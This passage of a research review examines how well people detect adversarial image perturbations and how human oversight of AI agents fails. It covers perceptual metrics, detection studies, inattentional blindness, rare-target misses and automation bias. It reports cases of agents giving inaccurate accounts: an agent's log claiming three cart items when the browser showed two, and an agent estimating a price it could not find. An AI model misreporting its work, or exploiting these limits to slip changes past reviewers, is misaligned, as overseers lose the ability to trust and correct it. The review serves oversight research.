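SSIM also failed, as did a distance based on the last hidden layer of Inception V3, an image classifier, because their values at the point where people first noticed a change depended on the type of change. For the macaw image, the median Inception V3 distance at that point was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for an adversarial attack. The attack targeted Inception V3, so it would be expected to change the classifier's features more than people's impressions. The result does not rule out LPIPS, because LPIPS compares several layers after rescaling them.

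The L₃ norm varied least at the point where the perturbation became visible, though it still varied considerably. The study used only three photographs, so this is weak evidence for making L₃ a new standard. The case against norms in general is stronger, because one clear counterexample is enough. Like the viewers in the study by Fezza and colleagues, these participants could compare what they saw with the original, which an overseer cannot do.

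### Norms as a minimal test

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits are "highly limited" as descriptions of real attacks, but defend them as a minimal test. A model that fails on small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker with more freedom, though a model that withstands them all may still fail in other ways. Croce and colleagues likewise describe robustness to small norm-limited changes as necessary but not sufficient.

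Adversarial testing is useful even when there is no attacker, because it searches directly for rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

This defence does not depend on what people can see, but it assumes that the allowed changes should leave the answer the same. Bartoldson and colleagues' results undermine that assumption for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where a model could score perfectly only by keeping labels that people reject. A smaller limit would reduce the problem. Failing the test is a good reason to distrust a model, but a safety engineer cannot learn from either a pass or a failure whether an overseer would have noticed the change.

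Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, considers the limit contrived, partly because often nobody checks the inputs. He would require models to withstand visible changes too, as long as the correct answer stays the same. He suggests plotting a model's accuracy against the size of the change, like a psychometric function. A score at 8/255 would then be one point on the curve. He also quotes Elsayed and colleagues, who argue against defining adversarial examples as imperceptible. Under that definition, adversarial examples for people could not exist, because a change that alters a person's answer has altered what the person perceives.

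### The perceptual threat model

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, built a threat model around perception. They write d* for the true perceptual distance, meaning how different two images look to people, and ε* for the threshold below which people cannot tell them apart. The threat model includes every altered image x̃ that the classifier gets wrong and that satisfies:

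d*(x, x̃) ≤ ε*

The threshold may depend on the image, which fits the evidence on masking.

Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS instead. They also replace the image-dependent threshold with one limit for all images. LPIPS partly makes up for this because it predicts masking fairly well, though less well on plain backgrounds. Their version of LPIPS leaves out the weights learned from human judgements and takes the square root of the total, so a limit of 0.5 on their scale is not equivalent to 0.5 in papers that use standard LPIPS.

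The objective of perceptual adversarial training is the same as before except for the set of allowed changes:

min_θ E [ max_{d(x, x̃) ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x̃), y) ]

The network learns from altered images within an LPIPS distance d of the original, however much individual pixel values have changed. Either a separate network or the network being trained computes this distance. In the second case, the network uses its own features, so the measure changes during training.

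Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. They used five attacks: one with an L∞ limit, one with an L₂ limit, one based on JPEG compression, one that shifts parts of the image slightly and one that changes colours. An image counted as a success only if the classifier classified it correctly under all five.

| Training | All five attacks | L∞ attack alone | Unaltered images |
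|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 32.5% | 45.0% | 72.6% |
| L₂ | 12.3% | 46.1% | 75.3% |
| L∞ | 0.5% | 55.7% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.1% |

The perceptually trained classifier had not seen any of the five attacks in training, so the method generalised better than training with a norm. The classifier still failed on two thirds of the images, and its accuracy on unaltered images was lower. Laidlaw and colleagues also designed an attack with an LPIPS limit, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

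### From 21 averages to one picture

Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check their use of LPIPS. They repeated the same-or-different test that Zhang and colleagues had used, showing workers the original photograph and the altered version one after the other in random order. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. Workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

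For each attack and strength, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 for the AlexNet version of LPIPS. This is good evidence that LPIPS can rank types of attack by average visibility, but much weaker evidence that it can measure how visible an attack is in a particular picture.

The correlation of 0.94 is between 21 averages, each covering about 133 pairs. Averaging removes most of the variation between pairs, so the relationship could still be weak for single images. If all pairs in a group had the same LPIPS distance, and departures from the overall trend came only from independent differences between pairs, the correlation between single pairs would be only about 0.23. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure is probably higher, because LPIPS also varies within groups and some departures probably reflect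 the type of attack.

The correlation also does not provide a cutoff for imperceptibility. At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, workers called 9% of pairs different for one attack and 27% for another, perhaps partly because attacks do not always use the full distance allowed. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the second attack, which reduced accuracy to 2.4%, as imperceptible, although 27% is far above the 4.1% of identical pairs that workers called different. Across the five attacks in the accuracy test, workers called between 11% and 42% of pairs different at the strengths used.

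A stronger test would choose a cutoff using some of the photographs, then count how often that cutoff correctly predicts whether most viewers see the change in the rest. Other researchers could try this, because Laidlaw and colleagues released their data. But the data include only about five answers per pair, so estimates of how visible each change is would be rough.

### Perceptual scores in work since 2025

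Laidlaw and colleagues worked with classifiers that sort photographs into fixed categories. Papers on vision-language models and other newer systems often use perceptual measures differently. They limit changes by L∞, then report LPIPS and SSIM to describe the results.

One example is *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which uses a limit of 8/255. The altered images had average LPIPS and SSIM scores of 0.067 and 0.892. For comparison, saving an image as a nearly lossless JPEG gave an LPIPS distance of 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. The paper describes the changes as small but does not claim they are invisible, since some can be seen on close inspection. The comparison with cropping may make them seem less visible than they are, because a slight shift can greatly affect a similarity score without a person noticing.

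*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for programs that detect AI-generated images, reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. The paper treats a lower distance as evidence of lower measured distortion, but not as proof that a change is too small to see.

Other papers rely more heavily on image-quality scores. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), on vision-language models, uses six such measures to assess "human imperceptibility". *Anti-I2V* (2026) presents a method that alters personal photographs to stop people from turning them into fake videos. The method's SSIM was 0.80, the lowest of the six methods compared. The paper attributes this to subtle colour changes that SSIM penalises more than people do. This is plausible, but it lets researchers count a good score as evidence of invisibility and blame a bad one on the measure, so only a test with viewers could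 show whether the changes are visible.

Recent results also confirm that perturbations with the same L∞ limit can differ greatly on other measures. *VeilLens* (2026), on protecting private information in street photographs from AI systems, compares two earlier methods at 8/255. One had 7.7 times the LPIPS distance of the other. The paper attributes this to the share of pixels changed, which was 99.3% for one and 61.3% for the other. Those shares differ by a factor of only 1.6, so the size or pattern of the changes probably matters too.

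Researchers have also tried to make perceptual measures harder to fool. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that small perturbations can completely defeat sexual-image detection that relies on standard perceptual measures. A measure built on an adversarially trained version of CLIP kept its accuracy under attack. Such a measure would be a safer basis for a perceptual limit but, like LipSim, would still need checking against what people see.

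*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test of how visible four attack methods are to people. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each method, all altered within an L∞ limit of 16 levels. The researchers told them that exactly half of the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% from each of two others. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, these percentages measure how visible the attacks are relative to each other, but not how often a person would notice them.

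## How often do people spot altered images when told to look?

People who know that some images are altered miss most changes limited to 1/255 and find most changes limited to 8/255. Their success at a given limit varies widely between studies because it also depends on the type of attack, the image and the question they have to answer.

### One epsilon, two detection rates

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant judged whether each of 50 bird pictures, 224 × 224 pixels, was altered. The pictures were ten photographs in five versions each, the original and four attacked at strengths of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw an example of the strongest attack, 8/255, and one of the weakest,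 1/255.

Participants almost always missed the changes at 1/255 and also did poorly at 2/255. They identified more than half of the altered images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Even a change of 1/255 cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 74% to 0.15% on photographs from the same collection.

The survey included unaltered images, but Redgrave and Czajka give the false-alarm rate only as a point on a graph. With a hit rate of 80%, d-prime, a measure of sensitivity that accounts for false alarms, would be 2.1 if participants called 10% of the unaltered images altered, 1.7 if they called 20% altered, and 1.1 if they called 40% altered. False alarms were probably not very common, since participants rarely called images altered by 1/255 altered, and those look much like unaltered ones.

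Redgrave and Czajka conclude that low-epsilon attacks are the greater danger where human operators could spot anomalies. However, the survey was easier than an operator's job. Four out of five images were altered, so "altered" was a sensible guess. Each bird also appeared five times, so people could compare a picture with other versions they remembered. An operator who sees mostly harmless images has reason to use a stricter criterion for calling an image altered, which would lower the detection rate.

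Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, ran a smaller study with faces. Their method slightly alters personal photographs to stop anyone from using them to train an image generator to imitate the person. They showed 26 volunteers 30 pairs of high-resolution photographs, with the original and altered versions side by side, at each of three limits on the size of the alteration. Volunteers had to say which photograph was altered, or that the two were the same. They were right 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

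Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance because there were three possible answers. But they mention no identical pairs, so "the same" was apparently always wrong. A volunteer who saw nothing would score 0% by always choosing it and about 50% by never choosing it. If volunteers chose "the same" half the time and were right on 70% of the other pairs, they would also score 35%, even though they had seen some of the changes. The result is therefore weaker evidence of invisibility than it seems. For the same reason, the perceptual scores calculated from these answers, such as −0.39 at 4/255, are not equivalent to d-prime.

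At 8/255, people did better with the birds than with the faces, although those judging faces had the original in front of them. Several differences could explain this:

- **The pattern.** Changes with the same limit can look very different, and the bird images came from attacks on classifiers while the face images came from an attack on an image generator.
- **The size on the screen.** On the 27-inch monitor from the earlier examples, noise that alternates from pixel to pixel has about 33 cycles per degree, which is hard to see. If a browser shows the picture at twice its size, the noise has about 17 and is much easier to see. Neither study reports how large the images appeared.
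- **The answers on offer.** A person in doubt about a bird could say "altered" and be right four times out of five. A person in doubt about a face could say "the same" and be wrong.

The content of the pictures probably had the opposite effect, since feathers and leaves hide noise better than smooth skin does. The studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters.

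### When attacks use their whole allowance

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, compared four attacks in the same experiment. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first saw an unaltered face and a strongly altered one. They then judged ten faces, one at a time, as altered or not altered, or said they could not tell. Eleven workers judged each face, and the table gives the share of faces that the majority judged correctly. Epsilon is on a different scale here, so it can't be compared with values such as 8/255.

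| Epsilon | NES | Bandits | SimBA | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 47% | 42% | 56% | 71% |
| 14 | 56% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| 16 | 64% | 60% | 55% | 95% |
| 18 | 61% | 56% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 60% | 54% | 59% | 97% |

Larger changes were generally easier to spot. For NES, which the researchers tested over a wider range, accuracy rose from 47% at an epsilon of 10 to 82% at 50. The small reversals in the table could be due to chance, because each figure seems to be based on about 100 faces.

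Square was much more visible than the other attacks, partly because it always uses the full epsilon limit, while NES and Bandits can stop once they fool the system. At an epsilon of 14, the average L₂ size of the change was 10.0 for Square and 5.4 for NES. Even at an epsilon of 50, the NES changes averaged only 9.1. An epsilon limit is therefore a poor guide to visibility unless one also knows how much of it the attack uses.

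Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no attack fooled the system every time while escaping human detection, but the Bandits attack came very close. At an epsilon of 20, it succeeded 99.8% of the time, and people judged 54% of the faces correctly, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Majority votes also overstate the accuracy of individuals, and oversight usually relies on one person's judgment. If eleven workers each had an independent 63% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 82% of the time. The accuracy figures also combine altered and unaltered faces, so they do not show the false-alarm rate.

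### SCOOTER and unrestricted attacks

Some attacks do not limit pixel changes at all. They might recolour a wall or redraw a background, relying on the result to look natural. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define the results as unrestricted adversarial examples if they meet three conditions. People must still give the image its original label, the model must get it wrong, and people must not rate it as noticeably more altered than genuine images. They write the last condition as:

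|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

R is a person's rating of how real an image looks, E is the average, x is a genuine image, and x′ is an altered one. Fazlija and colleagues set Δ to 0.2 on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

SCOOTER is their standard procedure for testing this condition. Participants work on a laptop or desktop computer, with instructions to set the screen to full brightness and turn off filters such as night mode. They then go through three stages:

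1. A colour-vision test with five images, in which a single mistake disqualifies them.
2. A comprehension check, in which they must find the altered image in at least five of six pairs. The instructions beforehand explain that odd colours, noise and unnaturally sharp edges all count as alterations.
3. The main task, in which they rate 50 genuine photographs, 50 altered ones and 6 attention checks. The attention checks are either badly corrupted images or images that contain an instruction to choose a certain answer. Failing two of them excludes the participant.

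The photographs come from ImageNet and mostly keep their original sizes. The procedure assigns them at random, so participants usually cannot compare an altered image with its original. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks, three that change colours and three that use image generators, with 346 participants in total after exclusions. In the first experiment, 74 of the 128 people they invited completed the study and passed every check. The results therefore describe people who were more attentive than average and knew they were looking for alterations.

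| Attack | Method | Mean rating, genuine | Mean rating, altered | Difference | Images that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14% |
| cAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92% |
| DiffAttack | Generator | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45% |
| AdvPP | Generator | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8% |
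| ACA | Generator | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 43% |

All six attacks failed SCOOTER's equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the difference is below 0.2. None would have passed even with a limit of 1. A seventh attack, designed to work on models not used to create it, also failed, with a difference of 1.01. An ordinary statistical test checks for evidence of a difference instead, so a study with too few participants could make almost any attack seem imperceptible.

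The altered images might have been harder to spot if the attacks had targeted an ordinary model. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a classifier trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255, which they suggest could have forced some attacks to make more obvious changes.

The 0.2 limit reflects normal variation between groups of raters, not a measurement of human sight. Fazlija and colleagues took random groups of 50 participants from the first three experiments and found that a group's average rating of the genuine photographs could differ from the overall average by almost 0.2. An average can also hide a few conspicuous failures. If 5% of an attack's images were rated 3 points lower than genuine ones and the rest were rated the same, the average difference would be 0.15 and the attack could pass.

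SCOOTER reports ratings rather than false-alarm rates, but these can be roughly compared with d-prime. Across the six experiments, the average rating was 0.87 for genuine images (standard deviation 1.30) and −1.26 for altered ones (standard deviation 1.17). The averages are therefore about 1.7 standard deviations apart.

Subtle alterations also made people doubt the genuine photographs. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, participants rated genuine images lower than in the other four experiments and spent over 8 seconds on each image, compared with 6 to 7. An overseer who expects subtle tampering may work more slowly and distrust more harmless content.

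Fazlija and colleagues also gave the images to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with similar instructions. It rated 96% of the genuine photographs as real, so it falsely flagged at most about 4%. It flagged 89% to 95% of the altered images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack, but only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. Its d-prime was therefore at least 2.9 for each of the first four attacks, 2.0 for ACA and 1.2 for AdvPP. On average it rated the AdvPP images as more real than altered, while people did the opposite. Using the model to rate every image from one attack would cost at most about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a study with people. A model is useful for a first check but could miss the subtlest attacks.

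Image-comparison scores were less useful. Fazlija and colleagues compared fifteen of them with people's ratings of individual images. TOPIQ, the best overall, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with those ratings. SSIM's correlation was 0.07 for SemanticAdv, the attack on which most other scores did best.

### What the original adds

A person who has both versions of an image can treat any difference as a sign of tampering, even if the altered version looks natural, while a person who has only the altered version has to judge it by what such images normally look like. SCOOTER's participants could do this because a red lizard or a strangely smooth background looks wrong. If somebody changes a price on a web page from $19 to $29, a person with both pages can find the change quickly, but a person with only the altered page sees an ordinary price.

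Single-image studies are therefore closer to oversight, though their participants also know that they are looking for alterations.

| Study | Question | Image size | Original available? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Is this image altered? | 224 × 224 pixels | Not alongside, but the same bird appears five times | Only on a graph |
| Xu and colleagues | Which of the two is altered, or are they the same? | "High-resolution", size not given | Yes | No identical pairs reported |
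| Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues | Is this face altered? | Cropped faces, size not given | No | Combined with misses |
| Fazlija and colleagues | How real does this image look? | Varies | Not normally | Average ratings only |

Only SCOOTER's instructions mention screen settings, and none of the four studies controlled viewing distance. Researchers could easily report the false-alarm rate. Laidlaw and colleagues did so in their crowd study, so readers can convert the detection rates of 9% and 27% for two of their attacks into d-primes of about 0.4 and 1.1.

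### Can a change affect people who do not notice it?

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested whether small adversarial changes influence people as well as machines. Threat models often assume that a change too small to notice affects only the machine, which would leave the person as an independent check.

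In one experiment, 389 people viewed pairs of 256 × 256 pixel images for as long as they liked. Both images in a pair were altered versions of the same photograph. The change in one pushed neural networks toward a category such as "cat", and the change in the other pushed them toward a different category, such as "truck". The original photograph showed neither, so participants might have to decide which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

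When pixel values could change by at most 2 levels out of 255, people chose the image that the attack predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to create the changes did so 85.3% of the time. These rates correspond to a forced-choice d-prime of about 0.07 for people and 1.5 for the network. People would score 52% if the change decided 4% of their choices and they guessed on the rest. The effect on people was statistically reliable and grew with larger changes, up to the maximum of 16 levels.

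People's answers to the same pair of images depended on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so they were not simply choosing the more distorted image. The effect also appeared in a version of the experiment that compared each adversarial change with its mirror image.

These experiments measured which image people chose when they could study the two versions side by side, so they do not show that the changes went unseen. In a control experiment, people judged the adversarial images to be more distorted than those with mirrored changes, so at least some of the changes were visible. The results weaken the assumption that small changes have no effect on people, but they do not establish that changes nobody can see have an effect.

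The influence is also unlikely to matter when the content of an image is clear. Participants made few errors when classifying single altered images, even with changes of 16 levels. An overseer's judgement is more likely to shift when the evidence is evenly balanced. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that altering a photograph could make a person look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

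*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) studied mostly visible alterations and patterns that seem meaningless to people. Participants were told that a machine had labelled some images in surprising ways, and were asked to guess its answers. In the first of eight experiments, participants saw abstract patterns that a classifier had mistaken for familiar objects. Given the machine's label and a random alternative, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

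People could also match altered photographs to a classifier's wrong labels. In one experiment, a small patch of noise in the corner had caused a classifier to mistake, for example, a subway train for a milk can. For all 22 images, participants preferred the machine's label to a random one more often than chance. An overseer who notices a strange patch might therefore be able to work out how the agent has mislabelled the image, but probably only with a short list of possibilities. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people could identify most of the machine's labels without such a list. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a critique by Dujmović and colleagues, who argue that the agreement between people and machines is weak and depends on the choice of images and the design of the experiment.

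Being able to guess a machine's answer offers people little protection against changes they do not notice. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the answer when an attack makes thousands of tiny changes across a whole picture, as in a well-known example where a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon. They suggest that the limits of the eye, or even of the screen, may be what stops them, since some of the changes are too small to alter any pixel a monitor displays.

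## What do people catch while supervising an agent?

People supervising an agent can miss things, even large and clear ones, that they would report in a detection experiment, where they know what to look for and have little else to do. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison using MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists giving the scans a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients (35%). Two radiologists who were told to look for that type of lesion in the same scans missed them in an average of 4.5 patients (7.5%), though the readers may also have differed in skill or in the time they took.

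### Unexpected objects and unnoticed changes

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count how often a team in white shirts passes a ball. About half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. A record of where a reviewer looked is therefore weak evidence of what the reviewer noticed.

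What people notice depends partly on what they are looking for. Hults and colleagues report that people who followed black shapes on a screen and ignored white ones noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one. Someone checking a price might likewise notice an odd number more readily than an odd sentence. Experience can also help. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But a meta-analysis of 38 articles found that standard tests of attention and memory hardly predict who will notice an unexpected object, so hiring people who score well on them probably won't prevent such misses.

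Hults and colleagues also argue that most medical studies of inattentional blindness do not clearly demonstrate it. To do so, researchers must use an entirely unexpected object, set a main task that does not require finding it, and ask people directly whether they saw it. One study put a gorilla in three X-rays, but anyone who spotted the first would then have expected more. By this strict definition, reviewers told to watch for anything suspicious do not have inattentional blindness when they miss something, because they were expecting some kind of trouble.

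People who expect trouble can still miss it. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive. One photograph contained an unexpected person. Of those shown a child running toward the road, 10% did not report seeing the child. More than half missed an adult or child standing close to the road.

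Change blindness is the failure to notice that something is different from a moment ago. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a researcher was asking a pedestrian for directions when two people carrying a door walked between them. While the door blocked the pedestrian's view, a different person took the researcher's place. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians tested noticed. A sudden change normally catches the eye because something moves or flickers, but an interruption hides that signal. The flicker test for compressed images works because it alternates the original and compressed versions without a break. An overseer who glances away from the agent's window, or who steps through a series of screenshots, misses much of that signal.

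### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compared mammogram readings in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, with readings of apparently real patients, where 1% did. Readers missed cancers in the second setting that readers had found in the laboratory. Lower motivation is an unlikely explanation, since people should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake.

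Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that target rarity alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40%. This happens mainly because people adopt a stricter criterion, while d-prime changes much less. People may also give up sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

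In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed rare lesions more often than common ones, although a similar earlier experiment had found a difference. People made few errors overall, so the task may have been too easy to show one.

Feedback seems to matter too. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on detecting road hazards, identifying abnormal blood cells and matching faces, in which rare targets made people more cautious only if they learned after each answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback is nearly always that no target was present. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks shifted the other way, counting borderline cases as targets.

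People supervising an agent find out about a needless interruption right away, because the page turns out to be fine and the task is late, but they may never find out about an alteration they missed. This uneven feedback probably makes them more reluctant to intervene. In a mammogram-reading task, researchers produced the opposite effect, making people more willing to report cancer by exaggerating how many cancers they had missed.

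### One altered page in 1,000

If altered pages are rare enough, a reviewer will be wrong about nearly every page they flag, even if their criterion does not change. This would happen to the observer in the earlier example, who had 80% hits, 20% false alarms and a d-prime of about 1.68, if someone had altered one page in every 1,000.

On average, the observer flags 0.8 of the one altered page and 20% of the other 999, which is 199.8. The share of flags that are correct is:

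0.8 / (0.8 + 199.8) ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

The observer raises about 250 false alarms for every altered page found. If each flag took two minutes to investigate, each discovery would take more than eight hours. By contrast, four out of five pictures in Redgrave and Czajka's bird survey were altered, and at that rate 94% of the same observer's flags would be correct.

A stricter criterion helps little. At a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the observer's hit rate falls to 39%, and still only 1.5% of the flags are correct. To keep an 80% hit rate with half the flags correct, the observer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, which means a d-prime of 4. People reach that level when a change is blatant, but a change small enough to count as a perturbation is rarely blatant.

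The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the real rate surely differs between a shopping agent and one that reads email from strangers. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer judges each page separately. A reviewer who knows that a site has caused trouble before can do better.

### Long watches and trust in automation

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection over a period of watching. Skinner and Giesbrecht's warning about criterion shifts applies to research on this decline, and it is also unclear how well the findings apply to reviewers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments watch for brief signals, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Someone following an agent live is closer to the people in those experiments, because a notice can appear and vanish, while someone reading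 the log afterwards can go back and is closer to the X-ray reader.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends instead of looking for independent evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the wider worry about human supervision of machines to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Once a machine does the routine work, the person supervising it gets less of the practice needed to step in when it fails. Reliable machines make this worse because people monitor them less.

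*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes a related habit, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers. When an agent produced more code than they could comfortably read, developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is partly sensible, because a test is evidence about whatever it tests. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one company, and interviews cannot show how common the habit is.

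### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Four recent studies asked people to check what an agent had done or seen. Two used manipulative websites and phone screenshots. The other two used computer code and answers to research questions, so they tested reasoning more than sight.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. Nobody told them the study was about dark patterns. To supervise, they watched a recording, which they could pause, and skipped the rest if they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

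People avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising, averaged over the 16 websites. Tang and colleagues say supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table of results shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person can shift a task's figure by about nine percentage points.

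Operator deserves part of the credit. On its own, it had avoided 11 of the dark patterns and had stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are the better test of the supervisor:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded choices | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
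| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

The average for these five was 33% when people worked alone and 54% when they supervised an agent. People did better as supervisors than as users, but supervisors still failed almost half the time, even though everything they needed on the pages was large enough to read.

Participants could avoid a dark pattern without recognising it. They often ended a task because Operator had done something they disliked, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and this counted as a success. Every site had a dark pattern, so stopping was never a mistake and the study has no false-alarm rate. On ordinary websites, a supervisor this quick to stop the agent would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

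Participants were slightly less aware of the manipulation when supervising. They said they had noticed none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several said they had looked only at the product Operator chose. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Eight said they often missed actions because they were switching between the agent's written plan and the web page. Watching an agent thus gives people a reason to look at only some parts of the page.

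### Checking an agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each using Magentic-UI, a system for supervising an agent that uses a computer. Magentic-UI shows a trace, a record of the agent's steps, explanations and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the child price, so it estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed.

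The failed pizza order shows that people can believe a written record even when the screen contradicts it. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. People recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each format had its own questions, which may account for some of the difference. In their explanations, people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that process but leaves out the details where the agent went wrong.

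In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary display with a full trace that had the checklist built in. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could use the web to check them. They accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. With the new display, they found errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

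Participants rejected 2 of 24 correct answers with the ordinary display, so their d-prime was roughly 1.5, lower than that of the observer in the base-rate example. They also knew that checking was their only job and had about five minutes for each answer, more than someone approving an agent's steps between other tasks usually has.

### Hidden defects and steady confidence

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a test in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning an error that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked.

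They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced how far people got:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. People missed the most defects early, when they checked the code but checked the wrong thing, for instance by rerunning the supplied example. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the person misread it, much as the radiologists looked at the gorilla without reporting it.

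Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had failed to fix a defect. They gave 43 confidence ratings for defects they failed to fix, and 34 of those were a 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence stayed between 3.9 and 4.3 in both rounds, whether or not people had fixed the defect, while success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. After seeing their first-round results, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their confidence was no better at separating successes from failures.

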